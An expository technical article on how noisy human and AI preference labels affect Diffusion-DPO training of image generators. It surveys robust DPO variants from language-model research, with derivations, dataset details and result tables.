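# Noisy AI-generated preference labels in training image generators, and what robust methods from language models leave unsolved

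## How image generators learn from preference labels, and how the labels go wrong

A text-to-image generator, which produces a picture from a written prompt, first learns from a large collection of captioned images. In a later stage of training, called preference tuning, it learns from comparisons to produce images that people like more and that follow the prompt more closely. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of two images for the same prompt and a label recording which one is better. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stability AI used preference tuning on Stable Diffusion 3. *VIBE* (2026) applies the same technique to an image editor, to remove visual artefacts and make edits follow instructions.

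The labels originally came from people, who are slow and cost money, so developers have turned to other AI models, including vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in text. Both human and AI labellers mislabel pairs, and *Di3PO* (2026), which proposes a way of building image pairs for this kind of training, names the quality of the preference data as a primary challenge. The damage a wrong label does depends on the formula that turns labels into a training signal, and that formula depends on how the generators work.

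### Making a picture by removing noise

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take an image $x_0$, choose a timestep $t$ at random, and add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, that is, random numbers from a bell curve:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + s_t\,\epsilon$$

The factors $\alpha_t$ and $s_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. At small $t$ the image is nearly intact, and at the last timestep only noise remains. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image, the timestep and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and added noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. Many models work on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

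"Noise" therefore has two unrelated meanings in this field. The training program adds Gaussian noise deliberately and stores its exact value, and the model could not learn without it. Label noise means incorrect preference labels, and nobody knows which pairs have them.

### From comparisons to a loss

The standard way to learn from pairs comes from language models. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of choice, which supposes that every output $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden reward $r(c,x)$ and that people choose between two outputs with a probability that depends only on the difference:

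$$P(x^1 \succ x^0 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^1) - r(c,x^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. People pick each output half the time when the rewards are equal, and pick the higher-reward output 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 2.

Developers used to proceed in two stages. They first trained a reward model, which learns to predict human choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the generator's reward, with a penalty for straying from a frozen starting copy called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both stages. Their argument begins with the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best generator $p^*$ is the reference model reweighted by the reward:

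$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$. Computing $Z(c)$ is prohibitively expensive, but it depends on the prompt alone. Two outputs for the same prompt share it, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the generator $p_\theta$ itself, for a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$:

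$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

Training averages this loss over all pairs. The loss falls when the generator raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the loser's. Rafailov and colleagues called the method Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

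### Diffusion-DPO

DPO needs the probability of an output, which a diffusion model does not provide. A language model generates text one token at a time and assigns each token a probability, so multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless denoising paths, and calculating the image's exact probability would require summing over all of them. Xu, Liu and colleagues had already identified this obstacle in *ImageReward* (2023) as a reason why reinforcement learning methods for language models do not carry over to diffusion models.

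Bram Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem with Diffusion-DPO, which approximates the probability instead of computing it exactly. Liu and colleagues describe the derivation. First, the DPO loss is defined over the entire path from noise to image instead of the image alone. Jensen's inequality then gives an upper bound on that loss that uses one random timestep in place of the full path. The bound still requires samples from the model's own denoising process given the finished image. These are unavailable, so the last step uses the forward process instead, which simply adds noise as described above. At a single timestep, the probabilities are Gaussian, so they can be compared using squared errors in the noise prediction.

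Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, give the resulting loss in full. It is easier to read with an abbreviation for how far the generator's error on the winner has moved from the reference model's:

$$\Delta^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2$$

With $\Delta^l$ as the same quantity for the loser, the loss is

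$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over preference pairs, timesteps and draws of Gaussian noise.
- $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$ are the winning and losing images after the addition of noise at timestep $t$, and $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ are the noise that went into each.
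- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network in training, $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model, and $c$ the prompt.
- $\beta$ sets how closely the generator must stay to the reference model.
- $T$ is the total number of timesteps, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight that depends on $\lambda_t$, the ratio of signal to noise at timestep $t$.

Many papers fold $T$ and $\omega$ into $\beta$. A negative $\Delta^w$ means that the generator denoises the winner better than the reference model does, and the loss is small when the generator has improved more on the winner than on the loser. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall while the generator gets worse at denoising both images, provided it gets worse at the loser faster.

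### The target label

Nothing in the loss requires knowing in advance which image goes first. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, call the two images $x^0$ and $x^1$ in arbitrary order and record the verdict as a number $z$, which is 1 if $x^1$ is better and 0 if $x^0$ is. The quantity inside the sigmoid becomes

$$a = -\beta\,(\Delta^1 - \Delta^0)$$

This is the logit, and $\sigma(a)$ is the generator's implied probability that $x^1$ is the better image. Diffusion-DPO then turns out to be cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training a classifier with two classes:

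$$\ell(a,z) = -z\log\sigma(a) - (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(a)) = \log(1+e^a) - z\,a$$

Its gradient with respect to the logit is simply

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = \sigma(a) - z$$

So training pulls the implied probability $\sigma(a)$ towards the target label $z$, with a strength equal to the gap between them. Plain DPO uses targets of 0 or 1, but the formula also accepts other values. With a target of 0.9, the pull vanishes once $\sigma(a)$ reaches 0.9, whereas with a target of 1 it doesn't vanish at any finite logit. Because the loss is linear in $z$, two copies of one pair with opposite labels have the same effect on average as one copy with a target of 0.5. Pham and colleagues use this linearity to merge several loss terms into a single term with a new target.

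The gradient also shows what a wrong label does. Suppose $x^1$ really is the better image, so that a correct label is $z=1$ and a flipped one is $z=0$. At the start of training the generator and the reference model are identical, the logit is zero, and every pair pulls with strength one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation for DPO. As the generator learns, the logit rises:

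| Logit | Implied probability | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Flipped ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

The ratio in the last column is $e^a$, so it grows exponentially with the logit $a$. Wrong labels therefore affect training more as the model learns, and at a logit of 2 a single flipped label cancels more than seven correct ones.

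Rafailov and colleagues designed this weighting to emphasize pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and when they removed it, their language model could degenerate. The weighting is sensible when the data is clean. But when the model and a label disagree, either could be wrong, and the gradient is the same in both cases. In work on language models, *ROPO* (2024) warned that DPO's weighting may amplify the effect of noise, and *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) observed that DPO makes strong updates on pairs that are likely to be mislabelled.

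We can calculate the size of this effect in an idealised case where a random tenth of the labels are flipped and all pairs share one logit, $a$. The pulls from correct and flipped labels balance when $0.9\,(1-\sigma(a)) = 0.1\,\sigma(a)$, which gives an implied probability of 0.9 and a logit of about 2.2. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the probability drops to 0.8 and the logit to about 1.4. The generator still learns to favour the better image, but by a smaller margin. Real training is messier because pairs have different logits and a large network can memorise individual mislabelled pairs.

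### Two collections of human labels

Most experiments on preference tuning for images use one of two datasets. The larger is Pick-a-Pic v2, the second release of a collection that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues described in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023). They built a free web application where ordinary users compared pairs of images generated from their own prompts. The user chose one image or declared a tie, and the application replaced the rejected image with a new one for the next comparison. The team required a Gmail or Discord login and banned users who judged implausibly fast.

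The training set of the second release holds 959,040 pairs, according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). A little over a tenth are ties, and removing them leaves 851,293 ordered pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *ToPO* (2026). *FestDPO* (2026) lists the models that produced the images as Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. These models are all well behind current generators.

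Paid contractors labeled the other dataset, HPDv2. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people, 50 to label and 7 to check, none with special training in art. They collected 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images, which came from nine generators and a set of real photographs. They also had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts, because user prompts often contain contradictory style words, such as "renaissance oil painting" next to "hyperrealist".

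One contractor ranked each group of four training images, and each ranking yields six pairs, so 107,515 groups become 645,090 comparisons. If a contractor mistakenly puts the worst image of a group first, three pairs are wrong, so errors within a group are not independent. In the much smaller test set, ten people ranked each group, so it is the only place where one can measure how often they disagree.

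### Wrong labels and contested ones

The simplest label error is the random flip, which affects every pair with the same probability whatever the images show, as a slip of the finger approximately does. If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the signal is weaker but the average target still favours the correct image, so more data helps. Random flips are also easy to simulate, and Zhang and colleagues did so by reversing labels in an image dataset. They caution that real deviant labels are probably less evenly spread, since these may depend on how hard a pair is to judge and on the quality of the images.

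Systematic errors depend on what the images contain. Pham and colleagues describe a vision-language model that favours illustrated, stylised pictures where people prefer photographic ones. It repeatedly mislabels such pairs, and having it label more of them produces more of the same error. Because the wrong labels are consistent, the generator learns them as a rule, and its logit on these pairs moves to the wrong side. This reverses the worked example, because the few correct human labels are now the ones that contradict the generator. They pull with strength 0.88, but the wrong labels outnumber them. A remedy that treats labels as suspect when they contradict the generator would discard the good labels here and keep the bad ones.

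People also disagree about some pairs. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people a pair from Pick-a-Pic, two fantasy illustrations of "a human girl who used to be a cat". Eighteen preferred the left image and seven the right, but the dataset's label favours the right. It would be odd to call that label an error, since the person who gave it may have meant it. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such disagreement, and under it an 18 to 7 split corresponds to a modest difference in reward, a logit of about 0.94. However, a single recorded label enters the loss as a full 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues put sincere disagreement and mistakes in one category, "minority samples", though they describe the two causes separately.

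Annotators disagree more about close pairs. In the HPDv2 test set, Wu et al. found that annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when the two images came from neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93.1% of the time when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with GLIDE, an older and weaker generator. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. With half points for ties, the guesses scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain et al. attribute the errors to outsiders not knowing what picture the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Some labels that look wrong to an outsider are therefore right for the person who gave them.

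If people's tastes differ in a stable way, pooling their labels loses information about individual preferences that cleaning the labels cannot restore. Two groups with firm and opposite tastes look indifferent when averaged together. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so researchers can distinguish opposing tastes from indifference. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal rewards for the 631 most active users in the first release and tests them on choices held back from training.

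A single labeller's criteria can also conflict. One image may match the prompt exactly but look dull, while the other is beautiful but leaves out half of what the user asked for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and left the trade-off to their labellers. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images, and gave them written guidance for contradictory cases. Either way, the label for each pair records only which image was preferred. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) points out that the standard preference model adds the different qualities up into one reward. The model therefore treats disagreement between people who see the same merits but weigh them differently as noise. *VIBE* avoids weighted sums because, it says, pushing hard for beauty can make an editor less faithful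 to its instructions.

These four problems need different remedies, and a single label does not show which of them is present. Identifying the problem requires collecting several judgments of the same pair or comparing labels from different sources.

### Scoring the result by machine

Researchers need to check whether preference tuning has worked, and asking people is again expensive. Most papers therefore report scores from reward models. Three of these recur:

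- **PickScore** comes from Kirstain and colleagues. They took CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space, and fine-tuned it on the first release of Pick-a-Pic. The score measures how closely the image and the prompt match in that space, and training treated a tie as a target of one half. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, slightly better than the human guessers, though at times it chose the prettier image over the more faithful one.
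- **ImageReward** comes from Xu and colleagues. It builds on BLIP, another model of images and text, and learned from 136,892 comparisons by annotators from a professional labelling company, over 8,878 prompts.
- **HPSv3** is the most recent. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained it on 1.17 million comparisons with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL as its base. Nine to nineteen people judged each pair in most of that dataset. The model predicts a bell curve of possible scores for each image instead of a single number, which lets it allow for labels on which the annotators were unsure.

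The scales are arbitrary and not comparable with one another. *ToPO* reports a PickScore of 20.9 and an ImageReward of 0.25 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Diffusion-DPO, and 22.3 and 0.93 for the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Small differences in PickScore mean somewhat more than they seem to. By Kirstain and colleagues' formula, an image that scores 0.2 higher than another should win about 55% of the time.

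A reward model also inherits the faults of its training labels. Liu and colleagues warn of circular reasoning when researchers optimise a generator with one reward model and then grade it with the same model or a close relative. Shared training data can cause a similar problem. PickScore was trained on the first release of Pick-a-Pic, and many generators are trained on the second, so a quirk of Pick-a-Pic's users can affect both the generator and the metric and appear as an improvement. Using a metric to select training data has a similar effect. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) picks its 512 training pairs by the PickScore of the winning image and later reports PickScore among its results. It also reports ImageReward and HPSv3, and gains on those are better evidence because they were trained on other labels. HPSv3 is less independent for a generator trained on HPDv2, because Ma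 and colleagues built HPSv3's dataset by extending HPDv2.

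## Why robust preference learning was first developed for classifiers and language models

People who train classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, dealt with wrong labels long before anyone tuned a generator on preferences. Most robust methods for language models adapt ideas from that research, including its usual assumption that errors occur at random.

### Flipped labels in classification

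Suppose a labeller reports the true class of an input with probability $1-e$ and the opposite class with probability $e$, whatever the input looks like. The flip rate $e$ is below one half. (Exponentials appear as exp in this section, to keep them apart from the flip rate.) Natarajan and colleagues (2013) showed that a trainer who knows $e$ can undo the flips on average without identifying a single wrong label. When both classes have the same flip rate, the corrected loss for a logit $a$ and a recorded label $z$ is

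$$\tilde\ell(a,z)=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(a,z)-e\,\ell(a,1-z)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss is exactly the loss on clean labels. If the true label is $y$, the loss for the wrong class, $\ell(a,1-y)$, has weight $-e(1-e)$ when the recorded label is correct and $+e(1-e)$ when it is flipped, so it cancels. The loss for the true class has total weight $(1-e)^2-e^2=1-2e$, which cancels the denominator. The correction increases variance because each example now contributes a larger and sometimes negative loss, and only the average over many examples is right.

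One can also pick a loss that needs no correction. Ghosh and colleagues (2017) studied symmetric losses, for which $\ell(a,0)+\ell(a,1)$ is the same constant $C$ at every logit. With flips, the expected loss is then

$$(1-e)\,\ell(a,y)+e\,\big(C-\ell(a,y)\big)=(1-2e)\,\ell(a,y)+eC$$

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so it has the same minimum, and the trainer doesn't need to know $e$. Cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition, because its values for the two labels add up to $2\log(1+\exp a)-a$, which grows without limit as $a$ goes to positive or negative infinity. The simplest loss that does is the probability the classifier gives to the class the labeller did not record, which is $1-\sigma(a)$ for label 1 and $\sigma(a)$ for label 0.

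The gradient of that loss has size $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$ for both labels. At a logit of 2, a correct label and a flipped label each give a gradient of size 0.10, whereas under cross-entropy the flipped label's gradient is more than seven times as large as the correct one's. But the gradient shrinks toward zero at both extremes of the logit, so a correct label does little to correct a classifier that is badly wrong on an example. The loss also doesn't preserve degrees of certainty, because it is minimized by predicting the more likely class with full confidence, whether that class is 51% or 99% likely.

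### The same corrections inside DPO

These methods needed little change for language models, because DPO is already a cross-entropy loss for two classes. Natarajan also co-wrote the paper that made the transfer. Preference data is slightly simpler than general classification, where the two classes may have different flip rates. *ROPO* points out that swapping the two outputs of a pair swaps the classes, so one rate is enough.

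Eric Mitchell, an author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It replaces the target label $z$ by

$$(1-e)\,z+e\,(1-z)$$

which is 0.9 or 0.1 at a flip rate of 10%. Classification researchers know this as label smoothing. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that smoothing leaves a bias in the loss and proposed robust DPO, which applies the corrected loss above. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the whole correction reduces to another new target:

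$$\frac{z-e}{1-2e}$$

The two formulas look alike but move the target in opposite directions. The table gives the targets for each recorded label, and the average target over random flips when $x^1$ is actually the better output.

| Flip rate | Method | Target if label is 1 | Target if label is 0 | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Plain DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10% | Conservative DPO | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
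| 10% | Robust DPO | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.00 |
| 40% | Plain DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 40% | Conservative DPO | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 40% | Robust DPO | 3 | −2 | 1.00 |

Flipped labels already move the average target towards one half, and conservative DPO moves it further, leaving almost nothing to learn at a flip rate of 40%. It does cap confidence, which limits how far the generator will go to fit any one label. Robust DPO restores the correct average, but its individual targets lie outside the range 0 to 1, so its gradient weight never drops to zero. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this weight exceeds DPO's by a constant, $e/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate. They acknowledge that the extra weight also applies in the wrong direction when the label is flipped, and they rely on flipped labels being the minority.

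That reasoning holds when many pairs share the same parameters and their errors average out, but a large network can also memorise individual pairs. For a memorised pair with a target of 1.125, the loss falls without limit as the logit grows, so robust DPO seems to depend on training stopping before this happens. The paper's proof covers a simpler setting, in which log-probabilities are linear in fixed features and the training data cover those features well. In that setting, robust DPO with a flip rate of $e$ needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels, or 1.6 times as much at 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

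Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-2-large, a small language model, complete film reviews from their first 20 tokens, aiming for positive reviews. A sentiment classifier, which served as the ground truth, scored four completions of each opening. This gave six pairs per opening, and the team dropped those with nearly equal scores. They then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Plain DPO had 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83, in line with the average targets in the table. The correction also raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94 when the team trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning.

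The team chose the flip rate in that test, but had to guess it for real human labels. For HH, Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, they set $e$ to 0.1. Robust DPO then improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The gain is much smaller than in the film reviews, and nobody knows whether a tenth of the HH labels are wrong.

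### Dr. DPO and ROPO: distrusting some pairs more than others

The corrections so far treat every pair alike. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a method, Dr. DPO, that needs no flip rate and gives each pair its own weight. It borrows from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the least favourable of many reweighted versions of the dataset. Let $P_i$ be the probability that the generator gives to the recorded label of pair $i$. Plain DPO averages $-\log P_i$. Dr. DPO minimises

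$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

In the gradient, each pair gets an additional weight proportional to $P_i^{1/\beta'}$, so pairs whose labels the generator assigns low probability count for less. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs whose log-probabilities are −0.1 and −1.0, the second of which has a flipped label. The weights are about 2 and 0 with $\beta'=0.1$, and about 1.4 and 0.6 with the default, $\beta'=1$. As $\beta'$ grows, the method approaches plain DPO.

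The name Dr. DPO is somewhat misleading. Ordinary distributionally robust training puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss, while Dr. DPO puts more on those with the lowest, so it is closer to a best case than a worst case. At the default setting, its loss is minus the logarithm of the average $P_i$. Minimizing this over a whole dataset is the same as minimizing the average of $1-P_i$, which is the symmetric loss from classification. This explains why Dr. DPO does not need a flip rate, and it means that its guarantee is again about random flips.

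Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on HH and flipped up to 40% of the labels. They measured how often the model's implied reward ranked test pairs in the same order as the human labels:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads in every row, though it too loses seven points by the last. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Dr. DPO won 56.7% of these comparisons when trained on unaltered labels and 61.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped. Flipping labels should not improve a method, so the win rates are probably off by several points, and the ranking accuracies are more believable.

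ROPO, another method from 2024, combines a symmetric loss with the removal of suspicious pairs. ROPO first examines whether a high DPO loss can expose a wrong label, as high losses do in image classification, and finds that it often can't because preferences are less certain than image classes. A photograph of a cat can be labelled "cat" with near certainty, but people may prefer one answer to another only 60% of the time. In that case, with 30% of labels flipped, DPO's loss is sure to be higher on the wrong label than on the correct one only once the generator's probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values. With the symmetric loss, they need only be within fifty points.

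*ROPO* therefore adds the symmetric loss to DPO's loss with 14 times the weight. It keeps some DPO because the symmetric loss alone would make the model strongly prefer one answer even when the choice is close. Training alternates between updating the model on the retained pairs and discarding the fifth of the dataset with the highest losses. For each discarded pair, the model writes new answers to the same prompt. The algorithm labels these as worse than the original answers and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This assumes that the model's answers are worse than those in the data, which becomes less plausible as the model improves.

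The separation works moderately well. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, wrong labels made up 60% of the discarded fifth under ROPO's loss and about 34% under DPO's. With 40% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B trained with ROPO beat the reference summaries 75.8% of the time, according to GPT-4, against 49.6% for DPO. ROPO was already 16 points ahead with unaltered labels, however, so much of that lead has nothing to do with the added flips. The ablation, on another dataset, separates the parts:

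| Training on UltraFeedback, win rate | 0% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and new answers | 91.1 | 87.7 |

The robust loss improves results by almost four points when many labels are wrong, but lowers them by more than one point when no noise has been added to the labels. Filtering helps further, and the new answers help only at the lower noise level. The 2024 version of *ROPO* tests the method on randomly flipped labels. The version published in 2025 adds four "practical noise settings" and reports that the method outperforms all its baselines in these as well.

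### Estimating which labels are wrong

Later methods try to infer, pair by pair, whether a label is correct. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, took up an idea from crowdsourcing, where statisticians had long estimated the true answers and the reliability of each worker together. RE-PO gives annotator $k$ a reliability $r_k$, the share of that person's labels that are right. The probability $w$ that a particular label is correct then follows from Bayes' rule:

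$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{r_k}{1-r_k}$$

where $P$ is again the generator's probability for the recorded label. The algorithm computes $w$ for each pair in a batch, uses it as the target label, and then moves each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels. If the generator's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, this procedure would recover the true reliabilities. The same recipe works with other preference losses, and Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7.0 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

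If an annotator is right 90% of the time and the generator gives a label a logit of −2, or a probability $P$ of 0.12, plain DPO pulls towards that label with strength 0.88. RE-PO sets the target $w$ at 0.55, so its pull is $w - P$, or 0.43. At a logit of −4, RE-PO's pull falls to 0.12, while DPO's rises to 0.98. By Cao and colleagues' own formula, RE-PO's pull towards a wrong label can weaken but not reverse as long as the annotator is right more often than wrong, because $w$ is then always larger than $P$. This contradicts their statement that the direction of training flips towards the true preference for a noisy label.

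RE-PO also models each annotator's error with a single number. It could learn that an AI labeller is less reliable than a person, which would be useful when a dataset mixes the two, but it can't represent a labeller that is excellent on most pairs and nearly always wrong on a certain kind.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does reverse labels. It softly sorts each pair as clean, flipped or tied by comparing the logit in favour of the recorded label with the running average and spread of such logits over recent batches. A pair far above the average counts mostly as clean, one far below it mostly as flipped, and one near it may count as a tie. The clean state uses the DPO loss, the flipped state uses the DPO loss with the label reversed, and the tied state uses a loss that pulls the logit towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO, and the correction is introduced gradually and acts most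 strongly where one state dominates.

The tie state matters for contested pairs, and its weight is slightly higher for them. On a dataset with several annotators per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The flipped state contributes more. In one set of tests, removing it cut the average win rate over DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie state cut it only to 57.6%.

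Because the evidence is relative to an average, some pairs will look flipped in any dataset. When Cho and colleagues corrupted 5% of the labels, the flipped state received 27% of the total weight, and at 30% corruption it received 47%. Some of the excess may reflect labels that were already wrong, and they warn against treating the weights as an audit of the data. Still, a method that reverses labels on this scale depends heavily on the generator being right. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the evidence may mislead when the generator and the reference model share a systematic error.

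Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. Dr. DPO (50.3%) and RE-PO (49.2%) roughly tied with DPO, and ROPO (46.7%) lost to it, although all three had beaten DPO in their own papers. A reward model judged the comparisons, and researchers tune their own method most carefully. Rankings of robust methods have changed from paper to paper, so a lead in a single paper is a weak reason to choose a method.

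### When the errors follow a pattern

Nearly all of these tests flip labels at random. GAPO, which Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) introduced in *Learning Where It Matters*, is one of the few methods with a published test on a simple systematic error. It measures how fragile the generator's preference is for each pair. For each batch, the algorithm finds the small change to the network's parameters that most reduces the average margin between preferred and rejected answers. It temporarily applies that change to measure how much each pair's margin shrinks. Pairs whose margins shrink a lot get less weight in the real update. The direction of the update stays the same, and each step takes about twice as long as in a comparable method without this temporary change.

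GAPO's weights are only a modest signal of which labels are wrong. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, flipped pairs ended the first epoch with weights 16.9% lower than correct ones. Of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30% had flipped labels, so most were still correctly labelled.

For the systematic test, the team followed the HH protocol of the Dr. DPO paper but chose which labels to flip by the length of the answers, so that the errors taught the rule "shorter is better". The figures are ranking accuracies on the test set:

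| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

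When 10% of labels are flipped according to length, Dr. DPO is still ten points better than plain DPO. From 20% on, it is worse than plain DPO, and its accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because once the generator has learned the pattern, it assigns the wrong labels a high probability, and Dr. DPO then gives them extra weight. The same explanation applies to any labeller with a consistent taste, for images as well as text.

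GAPO holds up better, but its accuracy still falls almost fifteen points between no flips and 40%, where it only equals plain DPO. Plain DPO's accuracy also fluctuates and is lower at 10% than at 30%, so gaps of two or three points in this table mean little. Dr. DPO's drop is too large to be a fluctuation of this kind.

### Doubly robust alignment

One line of work on language models comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, and does not assume random errors. To learn how patients would fare under a new drug policy, one can build a model that predicts outcomes, or reweight the observed patients to resemble those the new policy would treat. Each approach fails if its model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines them and needs only one of the two models to be correct. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference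 Problem* (2024) describes the reweighting part as a bias correction for the outcome model, and the same principle extends from treatment effects to loss functions.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied the principle to preference pairs. Their goal is a generator whose outputs people would prefer to those of the reference model as often as possible. To estimate that frequency they use a preference model $g(x,x')$, which predicts the probability that people prefer $x$ to $x'$. It may come from the data or from outside. For one prompt with outputs $x^1$ and $x^0$ and a human label $z$, the estimate is

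$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[g(x,x^1)+g(x,x^0)\big]+\tfrac12\left(\frac{p_\theta(x^1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^1)}-\frac{p_\theta(x^0)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^0)}\right)\big(z-g(x^1,x^0)\big)$$

The left-hand term uses the preference model to compare new outputs $x$ from the generator with the two existing ones. The right-hand term is a correction that takes the preference model's error on the human-labeled pair, $z-g$, and scales it by how much more or less likely the generator is to produce those outputs than the reference model was. If the preference model is correct, its errors average to zero, and so does the correction. If it is wrong but the reference probabilities are right, the correction removes its bias. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so errors of 0.2 and 0.1 leave a bias on the order of 0.02.

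The preference model's mistakes need not be random. It could always favour short answers, and the human labels would still correct it. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this robustness with film reviews. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that had never learned to write reviews, or both. The estimate's error fell steadily with more data when one of the two models was intact, but hardly fell after 800 samples when both were replaced.

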